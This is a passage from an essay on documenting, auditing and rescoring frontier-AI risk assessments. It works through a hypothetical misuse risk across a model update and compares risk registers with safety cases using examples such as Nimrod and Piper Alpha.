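| A sensitivity result | The change that would alter the decision, and how plausible it is | A launch depends on one unnoticed guess | Wisakanto and colleagues for logging sensitivity; the exact tipping point inferred |
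| Events that force rescoring | The list of events, compared with the incident log and release dates | A score outlives the model it described | ISO 14971 and Brundage and colleagues; a deadline for each event inferred |
| Independent rescoring of a sample | Second scores that the assessor gave without seeing the originals | Only one team would have given these scores | Inferred |
| Retention and tiered access | Old versions that nobody has altered, and a log of who read them | Someone loses or rewrites the reasons after an accident | EU rules for ten years, OpenAI for tamper-proofing, Brundage and colleagues for tiers; the access log inferred |

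A link may lead to evidence that is itself untraceable. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH", which actually refers to accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, in results from Artificial Analysis. Across the public results they collected, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and developers provided none. Their own paper gives two totals for the results it covers, 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the introduction, so a link should lead to the exact passage or file, not just a title.

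The events that trigger rescoring should include any sign that the tests missed something. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. At the hypothetical company, such a discovery should reopen every score that cites the old tests, including scores for models that have not failed. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change overnight.

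Independent rescoring is the least established item and probably the most informative, because only it tests reproducibility directly. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often assessors disagree. If a second assessor rescores 20 risks and puts five in a different band, the disagreement rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The company should pool several years of results before drawing conclusions about the rate, and meanwhile learn what it can from the reason for each disagreement.

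### What the records would cost

Checklists take a lot of mental effort, and different teams repeat the same work. Reuel and colleagues note that few people have adopted these checklists. Their tool collects much of the information automatically from existing sources and accepts incomplete entries. A developer could likewise have software fill in the model version, dates and links, so that assessors write only the reasons for their scores.

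The company also needs a rule for which of its 200 risks get a full record. It should require one if the impact score is 5, or if the assessor's plausible range crosses a limit that would change what the company does. Requiring one for every risk near a band limit would include nearly everything on the company's matrix.

If 30 of 200 risks need a full record, at four hours each, and the rest need a short one, at 15 minutes each, the records would take about 163 hours, or four weeks of one person's time. Full records for all 200 would take 800 hours. Rescoring 20 risks at two hours each would add another week. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that writing the records would take little staff time for a company that trains advanced models.

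Running the tests and waiting for a decision each take longer than writing up the tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, slow its releases. A standard that forces rescoring will sometimes delay a launch, but an exemption for urgent launches would remove the rule when it matters most. A fairer concession is to set deadlines for both assessors and reviewers. An unanswered objection would still stop the launch, but it could go ahead if reviewers missed their deadline without raising one.

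### Candour, lawyers and secrets

A form with a box for dissent does little if people are afraid to use it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. One of the three had helped to lead the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the dismissals could have made colleagues afraid either way, because staff who do not know where the limits are may keep quiet. An auditor could look for an effect by counting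 recorded objections before and after such an event, and by interviewing staff without their managers.

Lawyers may discourage candour too. A dated note that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% could be the plaintiffs' best evidence if the catastrophe happens. In an experiment Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a car maker more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company could reasonably conclude that it is legally safer not to record its risk estimates.

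Having no records also weakens a company's defence, but that matters little to an individual engineer who fears ending up in court. A 2005 American law is a partial model. It keeps certain analyses that hospitals share with patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, while ordinary medical records remain available to courts. A similar law for AI could protect individual estimates and written dissent but leave test results, incident logs and final scores open. If it protected the whole file, companies could use the risk assessment to hide evidence.

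Secrecy is easier to handle, because the company can show the full record for C only to an outside auditor. The public could still see the band, the date, the model version and confirmation that the auditor had checked the record.

The terms of such access need care. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

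This last right is worth copying into a standard, since readers at least learn that a gap exists. The restriction on interviews is more troubling for risk scores because the reason for a judgement may exist only in an employee's memory, and a company could then keep it out of a public report by declining to confirm it. A written record of the rationale would reduce the problem because the auditor could cite the record instead of the conversation.

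### Risk C after a model update

The hypothetical company plans to replace its main model with a more capable one. A new model is one of the listed events that require rescoring, so the company cannot carry over the old score for C without a decision. The old record stays on file and is locked. For the old model, assessors split the likelihood into three steps and multiplied the estimates for each. They now go through the same steps for the new model. The figures are invented.

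| Part of the record | Old model | New model | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario and scale | Version 1 | Version 1, with new dates | Risk manager |
| Impact | 5 | 5, with a reason for keeping it | Author and reviewer |
| Chance that the model offers real help | 50% | 80%, after beginners got further in a new trial | Head of testing |
| Chance that a capable group tries within a year | 1% | 1%, no new evidence | Threat analyst |
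| Chance that the group then succeeds | 10% | 15% | Outside specialist |
| Yearly chance | 0.05% | 0.12% | Author; reviewer recalculates |
| Likelihood, score and band | 1, 5, medium | 2, 10, high | Author and reviewer |
| Dissent | Expert E4: too much trust in safeguards | Still open, with a new reply | E4 confirms the wording |
| Decision | Release | Add safeguards before release | Executive who can stop the launch |

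The threat analyst has to sign even though her figure is the same. A more capable model might attract more attackers, so a lack of new evidence is a poor reason to assume that nothing has changed. The manager responsible for the launch date signs none of the scores.

The result is close to the limit. C would be medium again if the group's chance of success were below 12.5%, or if the chance that a group tries were below about 0.83%. The reviewer should therefore examine these two estimates most closely.

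The company's panel of five experts had given a median of 0.08% for the old model. The organiser should ask them again and keep both sets of answers. Multiplying the old median by 2.4, the rise in the three-step estimate, would give 0.19%, but the experts may not have reasoned in the same way as that estimate.

The company then adds a stronger filter and claims that it cuts the chance of real help from 80% to 50%. The yearly chance falls to 0.075%, and C returns to medium. The new band depends on that claim, so the record needs to include a test of the filter and an expiry condition. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the filter, C becomes high again until the company rescores it. The record should also keep the figures from before and after the filter.

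For a minor patch, two sentences may be enough to explain which tests the team repeated and why the old estimates still apply.

### When a safety case works better

The scored list of 200 risks is a risk register, while a safety case starts from the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

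For C, the main claim might be that releasing the new model keeps the yearly chance of an attack below 0.1%. The company would support it with three smaller claims, each of which needs evidence: the filter blocks dangerous requests, monitoring catches users who get past the filter, and thieves cannot copy the model and run it elsewhere. A reader can see from this structure that a theft would defeat both the filter and the monitoring, which a likelihood score of 1 does not show even if it is correct.

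A safety case is therefore the better tool for a single important decision that depends on several safeguards, especially if they could fail together. A register is better for covering many risks, comparing them and noticing when one changes. The company could keep a register for all 200 risks and write safety cases only for C and the few others that could stop a launch. A safety case still depends on judgement. Somebody has to decide whether 500 failed attacks on a filter are enough evidence, and that decision needs a recorded author, reason and date, like any other judgement.

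The US Food and Drug Administration has combined the two approaches. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. It later advised pump makers to submit a safety case that connects their claims to evidence, alongside the usual risk management. The reports may reflect poor compliance or the large number of pumps in use, so they do not prove that the earlier risk management files were useless.

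OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the process. A team member other than the author looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report that covers any flaws and separately assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

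The dissent report resembles the independent rescoring in the table, except that the dissenter has already read the case and may anchor on its conclusion. Asking her for an estimate before she reads the case would be an easy improvement. The vetoes are valuable, but only senior managers hold them. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

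The September guidelines would not help much with C, which mostly arises once outsiders can use the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover training and not deployment. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It wrote that its safety advisers and a board committee "may" review and oversee these decisions. A standard would have to specify which decisions they must review.

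Borrowing safety cases from engineering also raises a technical problem. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually argue that a system is safe in the conditions they designed it for, and focus on intended use rather than attacks. C is an attack, so the company's argument would have to cover people who change their methods whenever a safeguard works. Evidence from last month's attempts may be of little use in predicting next month's.

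In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects more broadly to using safety cases to decide when AI companies must stop. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on unprincipled judgement under strong pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval. He also notes that a safety case about deployment can miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods. He would prefer to slow AI development by law while researchers build a proper science of risk assessment.

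A safety document can give false assurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the key dangers. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified. These gaps were visible in the documents, but the people who should have challenged them did not.

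A register can give false comfort in the same way, and adding more fields would not prevent it. The Nimrod's paperwork needed a sceptical reader with the power to reject it. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become a checkbox exercise, and they propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. An executive who can't name a worrying open item for a risk like C probably hasn't read the file, so a safeguard that takes less effort is to require the executive who approves a launch to write down which open item worries her most and why she is going ahead.
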